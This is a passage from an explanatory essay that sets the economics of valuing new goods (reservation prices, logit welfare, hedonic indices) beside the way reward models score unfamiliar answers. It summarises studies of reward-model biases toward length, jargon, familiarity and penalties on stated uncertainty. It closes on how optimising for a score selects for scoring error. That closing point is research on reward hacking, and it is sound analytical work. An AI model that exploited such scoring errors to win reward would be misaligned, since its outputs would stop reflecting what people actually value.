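surplus = ∫ k p^(−σ) dp, from p₁ to infinity = k p₁^(1−σ) / (σ − 1) = p₁q₁ / (σ − 1).

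Dividing by total spending gives

gain = s / (σ − 1).

The other extension, which Hausman proposed, is a straight line that touches the demand curve at the actual price and has the same slope there. If a rise of 1 percent cuts purchases by σ percent, then along a straight line a rise of 100/σ percent cuts them to zero. The reservation price is therefore p₁(1 + 1/σ). The surplus is a triangle with sides q₁ and p₁/σ, so its area is p₁q₁/(2σ), and

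gain = s / (2σ).

For a good that takes a tenth of spending, the two formulas give these gains, as percentages of total spending:

| Elasticity σ | Constant elasticity | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Even someone who knows the spending share and the elasticity exactly has to choose between 10 and 2.5 percent in the first row. The straight-line gain, here 2.5 percent, is always less than half of the other. Hausman offers it as a lower limit, which is correct if the true demand curve flattens out as purchases grow, as most textbook curves do. If instead most buyers would keep buying up to some price and then all stop at once, the true gain could be smaller than the straight-line figure.

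Much of the larger estimate comes from prices nobody has seen. With constant elasticity and σ = 2, half of the surplus comes from the part of the demand curve above twice the actual price, and a tenth from the part above ten times the actual price. With the straight line, demand falls to zero at one and a half times the actual price.

These formulas treat the new good in isolation. The economist Robert Feenstra worked out the version for a whole household budget in 1994, for the case in which every pair of goods has the same elasticity of substitution. The statistician first calculates an index for the goods on sale in both periods, then multiplies it by

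(λ₁ / λ₀)^(1/(σ − 1)),

where λ₀ and λ₁ are the shares of spending that went to those continuing goods in the earlier and later period. In the tea and coffee example, the share of tea falls from 1 to ½. With σ = 3 the correction is √½, or 0.71, which agrees with the 41 percent rise in utility in the table of households. With s = 0.1 and σ = 2, the method gives a gain of 11.1 percent instead of 10. It needs no reservation price, only spending shares and one elasticity, which makes it attractive for shops' scanner data with thousands of new products. But it still assumes the shape of the curve all the way up, and near σ = 1 the answer is extremely sensitive to the elasticity.

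### Nineteen kinds of orange juice

Diewert and Feenstra used sales of frozen orange juice at one grocery store near Chicago to test how much the choice matters. The data cover 19 products over 39 four-week periods between 1989 and 1994. Two of the products first appear in the ninth period, and a third disappears and comes back twice.

They first assumed a constant elasticity of substitution, which they estimated at 6.62 by comparing how the quantities and sales shares of the 16 permanent products moved relative to one another. With that elasticity, the two new juices raised shoppers' utility from frozen juice by 0.83 percent. They then turned to the quadratic utility function for which the Fisher index is exact, and which can give finite reservation prices. With 19 products it has 190 coefficients, too many for the data, so they estimated a restricted version with 111 parameters from 680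 observations. Under this version, the two juices raised utility by only 0.13 percent.

The first estimate is about six times the second, and their 95 percent confidence intervals (0.75 to 0.91 percent, and 0.09 to 0.40 percent) don't overlap. The abstract of Diewert and Feenstra's 2019 working paper of the same title gives the ratio as about five. Diewert and Feenstra had expected a ratio of not much more than two from the shape of the curves alone. The remaining factor of about three arose because the quadratic function implied more elastic demand. A function with a single elasticity cannot represent two juices as almost interchangeable and two others as not. The assumed form therefore affected the slope even at prices where the store had plenty of data.

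Diewert and Feenstra suspect that the constant-elasticity figure is too high, because it assumes that only an infinite price would stop someone from buying a particular orange juice, when a finite price would be enough. The quadratic figure may also be too high. It assumes that shoppers who lose one juice buy proportionally more of all the others, when they could do better by choosing the closest substitutes.

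Neither function is easy to check. The constant-elasticity equations fit the data almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.994, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they predict a product's share of sales from the quantity sold. A share is price times quantity divided by total sales, so when quantities vary as widely as they did in this store, shares will follow them under almost any theory of demand. The quadratic equations predict prices, which is harder, and their average R² was 0.64. For the product that came and went, it was only 0.28. Even so, Diewert and Feenstra consider the constant-elasticity method practical for statistical agencies, and the quadratic one too demanding for most data sets.

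### A reward for every extra product

Many studies of new goods use the logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to choices among several products. A shopper's utility from product j is v_j, which depends on its price and features, plus a random taste term with the Gumbel distribution. The average utility that shoppers get from their favourite product is, apart from a constant,

ln(e^(v₁) + e^(v₂) + … + e^(v_J)).

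If there is only one product, with value v, measured welfare is ln(e^v), or v. If a firm then introduces an exact copy at the same price, measured welfare rises by 0.69, to ln(2e^v), or v + ln 2, although shoppers have no option they lacked before. If an extra dollar is worth 0.1 on the same scale, the copy appears to be worth about $7 to each shopper. Ten identical products would add ln 10, or 2.3, compared with one, and adding more copies would raise measured welfare without limit.

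The gain comes entirely from the random term. The model gives each shopper a fresh draw for every product, and the better of two draws is on average higher than a single one. Gong points out in *Pure Characteristics Models with Options* that some shoppers will always draw a higher utility for the new product than for any existing one, even if the two are identical. Ackerberg and Rysman (2002) describe the assumption geometrically in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*. Every product adds a new dimension of taste, so the market never becomes crowded. The results also depend on what the researcher counts as a product. A researcher who lists the BMW 330 and BMW 325 separately will calculate more welfare from the same cars than one who lists them as a single BMW 3 Series.

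The random term stands for real features that the researcher hasn't observed, and a genuinely different product may well add something new. But it is a mistake to assume that each product adds the same amount of novelty. Some economists have dropped the term, but Ackerberg and Rysman think this may err in the opposite direction, because products can then differ in only one unobserved respect. They suggest estimating from the data how fast the variety of tastes grows with the number of products. In one version of their model, new products crowd old ones off limited shelf space. In another, the random terms matter less in markets with many products.

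In 1984 Chrysler introduced the Dodge Caravan, the first modern minivan, and sold 170,000 in the first year. In *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (2002), Amil Petrin used four versions of the logit model to estimate how much money buyers would have needed to be as well off without it. The estimates are averages per buyer in 1982–84 dollars.

| Model | Gain per buyer | From observed features | From the random term |
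|---|---|---|---|
| Simple logit | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Corrected for the link between price and unobserved quality | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Tastes for features also vary between households | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| Survey data on buyers added | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

The first row implies that buyers would on average have paid more than $22,000 for a vehicle that cost them less than $9,000. It also implies that they much preferred the size, equipment and other observed features of their second choice, and bought the minivan because of a very large random taste for it. In the last row, the minivan's observed features account for most of the gain.

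The survey data in the last row described who bought which vehicles but contained no reservation prices. Minivan buyers, for example, had an average household size of 3.9, compared with 2.6 for the country as a whole. The data allowed the model to account for large families' tendency to switch between minivans and station wagons, which makes a minivan easier to replace. They also exposed an error in the third model, which put minivan buyers' average income at $99,018, compared with $39,476 in the survey.

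Even people who didn't buy a minivan benefited. In Petrin's preferred model, about 43 percent of consumers' total gain in 1984 came from lower prices on other vehicles, as rival firms responded to the new competition.

### Cereal and the consumer price index

Hausman's *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (1996) is a well-known attempt to measure the bias in a price index. It studied Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989, when it already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios. The study used 137 weeks of supermarket data from seven American metropolitan areas, and a demand system that let each pair of family cereals have its own degree of substitution. The cereal cost $3.48 a pound on average. Hausman estimated a reservation price of $7.14, with a standard error of $1.33, and a gain to consumers of $78.1 million a year, or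 31 cents per American. Prices in the data varied by around 50 percent but never came close to $7. When Hausman assumed a constant elasticity of substitution instead, the estimated gain was about three times as large.

The launch may also have led General Mills to raise the prices of its existing brands. A firm loses less by raising the price of one brand if some of the customers who leave switch to another of its brands. Hausman's model therefore predicts that General Mills would raise the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios by about 8 cents a pound and plain Cheerios by about 1 cent, which reduces shoppers' gain to $66.8 million. These increases are theoretical, because the data begin only after the launch.

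Hausman then extended the result to all cereals. About a quarter of the cereal that Americans ate came from brands less than ten years old. Hausman argued that if each of these brands had a reservation price about twice its actual price, an index that ignored their arrival would be 25 percent too high, or about 20 percent after allowing for the price rises.

Hausman calls the assumptions behind this calculation perhaps unrealistic, and the calculation also overstates the gain. It counts the full gap between the actual price and the reservation price as a gain on every box, as if people would have bought just as much cereal at nearly $7 a pound. The 25 percent gain comes from a Paasche index, while a Laspeyres index gives zero and a Fisher index about 12 percent. The study's own estimate of consumer surplus also suggests a smaller gain. It is about $32,000 a week in each city, where the sales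 figures imply that people spent about $70,000 a week on Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. At the same ratio, brands with a quarter of all sales would bring a gain of about 11 percent, which is still more than 1 percent a year over the decade.

In a comment published with the study, the economist Timothy Bresnahan questioned the estimated slope of the demand curve. To learn how shoppers respond to prices, a researcher needs price changes that did not result from changes in demand. Hausman looked for these by comparing cities, and if a brand's price rose in Boston and Chicago at the same time, he attributed the rise to costs. But a national advertising campaign or a fad could also push up prices in both cities. The data would then show strong sales at high prices, and shoppers would seem to care less about price than they do. The estimated demand curve would be too steep, which would exaggerate both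 the reservation price and the gain. Hausman also argued that supermarkets do not adjust prices to demand from week to week, but Bresnahan doubted that advertising campaigns take retailers by surprise.

Also in 1996, a commission of economists appointed by the Senate and chaired by Michael Boskin concluded that the American consumer price index as a whole overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 points to new products and better quality, and most of the rest to substitution. In 2003 David Lebow and Jeremy Rudd, economists at the Federal Reserve, put the total at about 0.9 points and the part from new products and quality at about 0.4. Both totals add up judgements about many categories of spending, and each judgement is open to objections like those to the cereal study.

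For some goods, the bias may instead make the index too low. Reinsdorf, Liegey and Stewart, in *New Ways of Handling Quality Change in the US Consumer Price Index*, point out that makers of clothing and cars tend to raise prices when they introduce a new style or model. If the agency replaces the old model with the new one without comparing their prices, it misses the increase.

### Computers and electricity

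The personal computer is a harder case than a new cereal, because nothing before it did the same job. Greenwood and Kopecky estimate that by 2004, the arrival of personal computers in 1977 and the later fall in their price had given American consumers a gain worth 2 to 3 percent of their total spending. The quality-adjusted price of a computer fell by a factor of more than 700 over that period, yet computers, peripherals and software made up only about 0.6 percent of spending.

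With a share of 0.6 percent, the constant-elasticity formula gives a gain of 2 percent if σ is 1.3, 6 percent if σ is 1.1, and 12 percent if σ is 1.05. The straight-line formula gives less than 0.3 percent in all three cases. Greenwood and Kopecky think the straight line seriously underestimates the gain from computers. They also reject the conventional curve, because it implies that people would buy some fraction of a computer at any price. Their utility function adds a constant to the number of computers before applying that curve. Owning none then gives a finite utility, and at a high enough price nobody buys. They chose the constant and the other parameters to fit national data on prices and spending from 1977 onwards.

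These data are much better than those for most new goods, including frozen juice and cereal, because they follow the product from almost no sales through an enormous fall in price. But the first machines that sold in large numbers were already cheap enough that some people wanted them, so the top of the demand curve still has to be extrapolated.

Greenwood and Kopecky ran into a further difficulty when they applied the same method to electricity. The gain from a new good can be measured in two ways. The compensating variation is the most income that someone who has the good could lose without being worse off than if it had never existed, so it cannot exceed 100 percent of income. The equivalent variation is the extra income that someone without the good would need to be as well off as with it, and it has no upper limit. The two are close for small gains. For electricity, the compensating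 variation was 92 percent of consumption, but the equivalent variation did not exist. In their model, the utility that people get from all other goods approaches a limit as they buy more, and that limit is below the utility of a household with electricity, so no amount of extra income could compensate a household for going without it.

### Pricing the features instead of the product

Hedonic regression avoids the reservation price by treating a product as a bundle of features. The statistician uses the prices of existing products to estimate what each feature adds, then predicts what a new product would have cost in the earlier period. Suppose that last year a basic coffee maker cost $40, one with a timer $50, and one with a built-in grinder $80. A regression on the logarithm of price would give a multiplier of 1.25 for a timer and 2 for a grinder. This year a firm introduces a machine with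 both, at $90. The regression predicts that it would have cost 40 × 1.25 × 2 = $100 last year, so the statistician records a 10 percent price drop.

The new machine combines old features in a new way, and last year's prices contain evidence about each of them. The statistician still has to assume that the two effects multiply, because those prices don't show whether they do. Suppose instead that the new machine is the first to brew from pods. Last year's prices then contain no evidence about the effect of pods. The statistician could estimate it from this year's prices, but applying that estimate to last year treats pods as if shops had already sold them at the same premium, so the index shows no gain from their invention. Ian Crawford and Peter Neary's *New characteristics and hedonic price index numbers* (2019) addresses this problem.

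Even for a new mixture, the regression predicts a market price, not the product's value to buyers. If a coffee maker with a timer and a grinder appears at $90, someone who would have paid $150 for it gains $60, but the regression shows a gain of only $10. Bresnahan notes that hedonic studies leave out this surplus because they implicitly treat new products as perfect substitutes for existing ones.

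Listing the features can also be difficult. Hausman doubted that anyone could usefully describe Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios by its quantities of apple and cinnamon, and recalled a model of the demand for French champagne in which the bubble content never turned out to matter. Ehrlich and colleagues avoid this problem for food by training neural networks to predict prices from short text descriptions of the products, much as a reward model computes a score from the text of an answer. To allow for features missing from the data, they also use a two-step method, in which the part of a product's price that its listed features don't explain is used to help predict how its price will change. But a product that has just arrived has no earlier price from which to calculate this part.

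In the data Ehrlich and colleagues used, hedonic Törnqvist indices showed annual inflation 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower than traditional Laspeyres indices did, with especially large differences for consumer technology. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution index that also allowed tastes for existing products to change showed inflation 3.2 to 12.4 points lower. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer the hedonic indices because small changes in method hardly affect them, whereas the other index depends heavily on how long a product must have been on sale before it counts as established. That stability is a good reason to prefer them, but it can't show that they account for new features correctly, because every version relies on features that earlier products already had.

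### Asking people what they would accept

A new good has no earlier price, and many digital services are free, so their current price isn't useful either. In 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues, including Diewert, proposed valuing such goods by asking people how much money they would accept to give one up. They called the measure GDP-B, where B stands for benefits. To encourage honest answers, the researchers made the offer real for some randomly chosen participants, who were paid only if they stopped using the service. The median American user wanted a little over $40 to give up Facebook for a month. Counting this benefit would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004.

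The method needs no demand curve beyond the range of observed prices, because each answer is about having the good or going without it. But the sum a person would accept to give up Facebook for a month need not be a twelfth of the sum for a year. The question is also closer to the equivalent variation than to the compensating variation, so the answers may have no upper limit, and some people might refuse any sum to give up electricity or running water.

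Adding up the answers for different goods can also understate their combined value. Suppose two search engines are equally good and both free. A person who can keep one of them would give up the other for almost nothing, so asking about each one separately would give a value close to zero, even if losing both would do serious harm. The logit model instead overstates the value of the second search engine, counting it as a gain of ln 2.

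People also need to be familiar with a good before they can answer. A Facebook user can compare a month with it to a month without it, but before 1977 few people could have said what it would take for them to give up a personal computer. These surveys can therefore help value a new good after it has spread, but they are much less useful before anyone has used it.

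## How reward models score outcomes unlike those compared

A statistician has no earlier price for a new good, and a survey can't value a good that nobody has used. A reward model, however, immediately scores any text, including kinds of answers that no annotator has judged. That score depends only partly on the annotators' choices. It also depends on the form of the reward model and the language model the developer built it from.

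### What comparisons can identify

In economics, data identify a quantity if they rule out every value but the true one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls identification the defining challenge of econometrics, which mostly works with choices people have already made. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had simulators that could produce as many trials as they wanted, so computing time limited them more than data did. Developers who train reward models have the economist's problem, because they have a limited number of human choices, all between answers that someone decided to compare.

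The simplest case is a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for every answer. Suppose annotators have compared answers A, B and C with one another. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that maximize

sum over all comparisons of ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

If nobody compared a fourth answer, D, with the others, D does not appear in this sum, so a score of −100 for D fits the data exactly as well as a score of 100. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this objective constrains only the differences between scores. None of the compared pairs includes D, so the data do not constrain how its score differs from the others.

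Comparing D with a fifth answer, E, doesn't show how D ranks against A, B and C if nobody has compared D or E with any of them. The comparison identifies the gap between D and E, but both could still be far better or far worse than the first three. We can rank two answers from the data only if a chain of comparisons connects them.

Even a direct comparison may set no upper limit on the gap between two scores. If all ten annotators choose A over B, the fit keeps improving as the gap widens, so no finite gap fits best. The choices do set a rough lower limit. If the true chance of choosing A were below 74 percent, all ten would choose it less than one time in twenty, so the gap is probably at least 1.05. Similarly, if a shopper buys no coffee at $5, the reservation price is at most $5 but could be anything below that. Developers keep the gap finite by stopping training early or penalizing large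 scores, and its size then depends on when they stop or how heavy the penalty is.

### Filling the gap with features

Real reward models don't have a separate score for each answer. In the standard design, which Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, used for their experiments, a language model turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers. A final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

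r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_nφ_n.

The numbers φ are the features of the answer, and training adjusts both their weights and the language model that computes them. A hedonic regression has the same form, with a product's price on the left and its features, such as a timer or a grinder, on the right. But a statistician chooses and names those features, and will notice when a new product has one that isn't on the list. A reward model's features have no names, and the model computes a value for each of them for any text, so there is no similar way to notice that an answer has a new feature.

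Suppose that medical answers vary in only two features, the number of correct facts and the number of citations. Answer A has 1 of each, B has 2 of each and C has 3 of each. Annotators choose B over A 73 percent of the time, C over B 73 percent of the time, and C over A 88 percent of the time. The score gaps are therefore 1, 1 and 2. All four formulas below reproduce these gaps exactly, but when a new answer, D, has 1 fact and 4 citations, they give D different scores.

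| Formula for the score | Score of C | Score of D | Predicted chance that D beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| Citations | 3 | 4 | 73% |
| ½ × facts + ½ × citations | 3 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 2 × facts − citations | 3 | −2 | 0.7% |

With fixed features, the trained weights depend on their starting values. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the difference between the two compared answers in that feature. Here the answers always differ by as many facts as citations, so every step adds the same amount to both weights. Training brings their sum to 1 but never changes the difference between them. If both start at zero, they end at ½ each, as in the third row. If the weight on citations starts 1 higher than the weight on facts, they end at the values in the second row. A million more comparisons among A, B and C would not change the difference between the weights,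 but a few hundred between C and D would largely determine it.

A hedonic regression has the same problem if every coffee maker with a timer also has a grinder. The standard errors of the two coefficients would become very large, which would warn the statistician. An ordinary reward model, however, returns a single number for D, with no standard error.

An answer may also have a feature that none of the compared answers had, such as a diagram. The weight on diagrams is multiplied by zero in every comparison, so training doesn't change it. If the weight started at zero, the model scores the answer as if the diagram weren't there, much as a hedonic index shows no gain from the invention of coffee pods. But few features in a real network are as specific as "contains a diagram". A diagram drawn in text characters may share features with computer code, tables or garbled text, and its score will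 depend on how annotators judged those.

### Dogs, cats and felines

The rule that turns scores into choices is a further assumption. The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of the logit model, which assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio of people who choose A to people who choose B does not depend on which other options are available.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a language model that guesses a person's favourite pet. Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, so "dog" and "cat" each win half of their comparisons and receive the same score. If "feline" is added with the same score, the logit model predicts that each of the three will win a third of the time. But dog lovers have no reason to change their minds, so "dog" should still win half of the time, while cat lovers divide their votes between "cat" and "feline". The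 same flaw made an exact copy of a product look like a gain to shoppers.

If a developer fits scores to those realistic choices, the error moves into the scores. "Dog" wins half the time and "cat" a quarter, so the logit model scores "dog" higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, although people like the two animals equally.

Xu and colleagues produced such an error in a working reward model. They asked two of OpenAI's models whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that made it look for an informative answer 70 percent of the time and a concise one otherwise. In one training set, the annotators made 800 comparisons, each between one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the other, each comparison had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The annotators chose a GPT-4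 answer about 70 percent of the time in both sets.

When trained on pairs, the reward model predicted about 70 percent of choices correctly in a later test and almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. When trained on choices among four answers, it did worse than guessing because it scored the short answers higher. The scores reversed because the three informative answers split the choices among themselves. If they share 70 percent of the choices equally, each wins about 23.3 percent, while the single short answer wins 30 percent. The logit model then scores the short answer higher by ln(30/23.3), or 0.25. Trained on pairs, it would have scored the informative answer higher by ln(70/30), or 0.85.

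Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual approach, which trains a reward model on pairs and then trains the policy to score highly. A pair contains no third answer that could divide the votes. Votes split evenly between "dog" and "cat", "dog" and "feline", and "cat" and "feline", so equal scores fit all three pairs. The problem affects developers who want to learn from choices among more than two answers, such as a customer service agent's pick from several suggested replies.

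It can also appear with pairs if the developer uses a method that treats the policy's own probabilities as the scores. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one idea, which the model can express in 10 ways, and 40 percent prefer another, which it can express in n ways. Fitting the probability of each wording to the pairwise choices gives the more popular idea a total probability of

15 / (15 + n).

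This is 60 percent when n is 10, which matches the population, but 13 percent when n is 100. Longer answers have many more possible wordings, so Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers even when most people prefer a short one.

### Familiar words and familiar styles

A reward model might favour familiar answers, because its features come from a language model trained to predict ordinary text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open-source reward models on very unusual answers. It scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or other short string that a language model handles as one unit. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including fragments of computer code.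 Few annotators are likely to have compared one-token answers, so most of these replies are probably very different from the answers compared in the models' training data.

Commoner words tended to score higher. Since pleasant words are also commoner in English, Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis with an allowance for how positive or negative each word is. These are the numbers of models with a statistically significant link between a word's frequency and its score:

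| Question | Without the allowance | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they encounter often. They suspect that the effect comes from the underlying language models. The evidence for a general pull toward the familiar is at most moderate, because the allowance removes most of the link with frequency for "best". Such a link is also not necessarily an error. Someone asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word may well say "love", which is a common word and a good answer.

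The rankings of all ten models correlated positively with one another, but they differed a good deal, and part of the difference depended on which language model the developer had started from. One model placed "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, above "wonder" and "hope", and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes. A second model from the same developer put "freedom" first and gave many of its lowest scores to stray pieces of code.

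Both of those models also gave words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", some of their lowest scores. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training examples. If so, this is a more harmful version of the problem with facts and citations, because mentions of a group occurred together with abuse of it in the comparisons, and the models gave a low score to the mention alone.

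A preference for familiar text could also come from the annotators. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues of a bias towards familiar text in human preference data, which they named typicality bias. If that is the source, a reward model that gives familiar text higher scores may be predicting the annotators correctly, and any mistake is theirs. But the paper also cites 2024 work by Wataoka and colleagues in which language models used as judges gave easily predictable text higher scores than human raters did, a difference that human taste alone can't explain.

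In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) looked at the style of particular language models. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts, then had reward models built on three families of language model rank the answers. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. The difference was small but statistically significant.

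Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured style more finely. They used ten language models to calculate how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one model compared with the others. An answer that is unusually probable under a Llama model is in something like Llama's style. They correlated this measure with the scores from five reward models. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was about 0.1, or about 1 percent of the variation in the ranking of scores. For some combinations of reward model and style, it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, or 4 to 16 percent of the variation. Some of these larger correlations were negative, so a recognizable style could lower an answer's score as well as raise it.

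### A judge's taste before and after training

Language models usually write more predictably after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. If it also taught them to favour predictable writing, a model used as a judge would mark down original writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released a copy of the model after each stage of training. The seven copies wrote 1,389 very short stories. Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each story being the better one.

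The stories became more predictable after post-training, as expected. Their surprise per token, measured by an outside model, fell 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr. Judging hardly changed, and no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. But with only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

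Before any post-training, OLMo-2's judge already slightly favored predictable stories, while Zephyr's slightly favored less predictable ones. Neither result shows that predictability itself drove the choices. The two stories in a pair always came from different stages of training, so a judge that favored predictable stories would make much the same choices as one that favored later-stage stories for other reasons. The judges were also language models choosing between two letters, and a reward model trained on human comparisons might behave differently.

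When asked which text was "more creative", both untrained models nearly always chose a story over the same words in random order. After the first stage of post-training, one of the judges, Zephyr, chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. When asked which text was better, it still chose the real story 88 percent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think that training led this judge to treat "creative" as meaning merely unusual.

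### Jargon, lists and length

Some biases are unrelated to familiarity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote one answer to each of 100 questions, adding much more of the feature and changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three language models used as judges. On average, a model disagreed with the majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

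Some of this may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this is a score gap of 0.18. The tendency is weak and could easily reflect something else, such as experts writing better answers. When the jargon was exaggerated and little else changed, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

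Lists had a larger advantage in the training sample, winning 65.5 percent of the comparisons in which only one answer used them. Here the extrapolation worked fairly well, as both the reward models and people strongly favoured the rewritten answers with lists, and they disagreed in only about 15 percent of cases. The strength of a pattern in the training data therefore doesn't show whether the pattern is a good guide to unfamiliar answers.

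Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people choosing an answer and at +0.36 with a reward model scoring it higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. Like the comparison of C with D in the earlier example, these pairs vary one feature while holding the others roughly constant. The average rate of disagreement with people fell modestly, from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but a developer can make such pairs only for features that somebody has thought of.

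Some reward models favor long answers, while others penalize them. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and prepared three answers to each: a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct one of nearly 480. If length had no effect, a reward model would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older model did little better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but much better when the correct one was padded. Several newer models made more mistakes when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

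All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized expressions of uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. The phrase also lowered the scores of incorrect answers. Reward models would probably score a new kind of answer too low if it included more honest statements of uncertainty.

### When the answers change

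Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it picks the best of several answers. RewardBench 2, built by Malik and colleagues, mostly uses questions from real chatbot users that earlier tests had not included. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. Part of the drop comes from the format, because most questions now have four possible answers instead of two, which lowers the expected score from guessing from 50 percent to 25. Accuracy also varied widely by subject. The best model on RewardBench 2 was right about 97 percent of the time on safety but 66 percent on exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

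A good result on such a test doesn't guarantee good scores once the answers change. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same small language model, Tulu 3, and measured its average performance on nine tasks. It started at 54.1. They also had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers that the untrained Tulu had written to questions from a partly different set of tasks. Four of the reward models show the pattern:

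| Language model and training prompts behind the reward model | Benchmark score | Choosing the best of 16 | Tulu after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, similar and other prompts | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, similar prompts only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, other prompts only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama, similar and other prompts | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model in the last row had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and was the best at choosing among Tulu's answers, but training on its scores barely improved Tulu. Training on the scores of the far less accurate reward model in the second row added about 6 points. The mismatch in the last row was not even very large, since Tulu and this version of Llama were both trained from the same base model.

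Coverage may explain this. The 16 answers all came from Tulu before training. Training changes what Tulu writes, so a reward model that was accurate on those answers can be inaccurate on later ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't measure each reward model's accuracy on the answers Tulu wrote during training. It does show that a single accuracy figure on fixed answers is a poor basis for choosing a reward model to train with.

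Some reward models write a critique of an answer before they score it. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that these models generally handle unfamiliar problems better than models that return only a number. In one experiment they report, a language model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked one. On problems like those in the reward model's training data, the picked solution was correct 91.0 percent of the time with the number-only model and 93.4 percent with the critique-writing model. The gap was wider on harder mathematics unlike the training data, where the figures were 39.0 and 44.6 percent. Liu and colleagues still consider reliable scoring outside the training range an unsolved problem, and they note that critiques make scoring slower and more expensive.

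### Too high or too low

If other prices stay the same, leaving out a new good can only make a price index too high. But a reward model can score novel outcomes either too high or too low, even when it has a single, consistent bias.

The medical answers make this precise. Suppose the true value of an answer is its number of facts, f, and the reward model has learned a weight of w on citations, c, and 1 − w on facts. Then

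score − true value = w × (c − f).

For every answer that annotators compared, c equals f, so the error is zero whatever w is. For other answers, the error grows with the gap between citations and facts. If w is ½, the answer with 1 fact and 4 citations scores 1.5 points too high, and an answer with 4 facts and 1 citation scores 1.5 points too low. If w is negative, the first answer scores too low and the second too high. The annotators' choices don't determine w or which kinds of new answers will turn up.

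Part of the error can still have a predictable direction. If each quality has diminishing returns and the model extrapolates linearly, it will overrate extreme answers, as in the earlier example of thoroughness and clarity. But a neural network may not extrapolate linearly, and errors from confusing one feature with another can be larger and go either way. Across a varied set of new answers not selected by score, overrating and underrating may roughly cancel out, so the average score could be about right even though many individual scores are badly wrong.

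## What changes when the index becomes the target

Scoring errors that cancel out across a random set of new answers stop cancelling when training selects answers by score. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of a kind that no annotator has judged. Each is truly worth 0, and its score is a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the 100 scores will be close to 0, which is correct, but the highest will be 2.5 on average, and all of that is error. With 10 answers, the highest score would average 1.5, and with 10,000 it would average 3.9.

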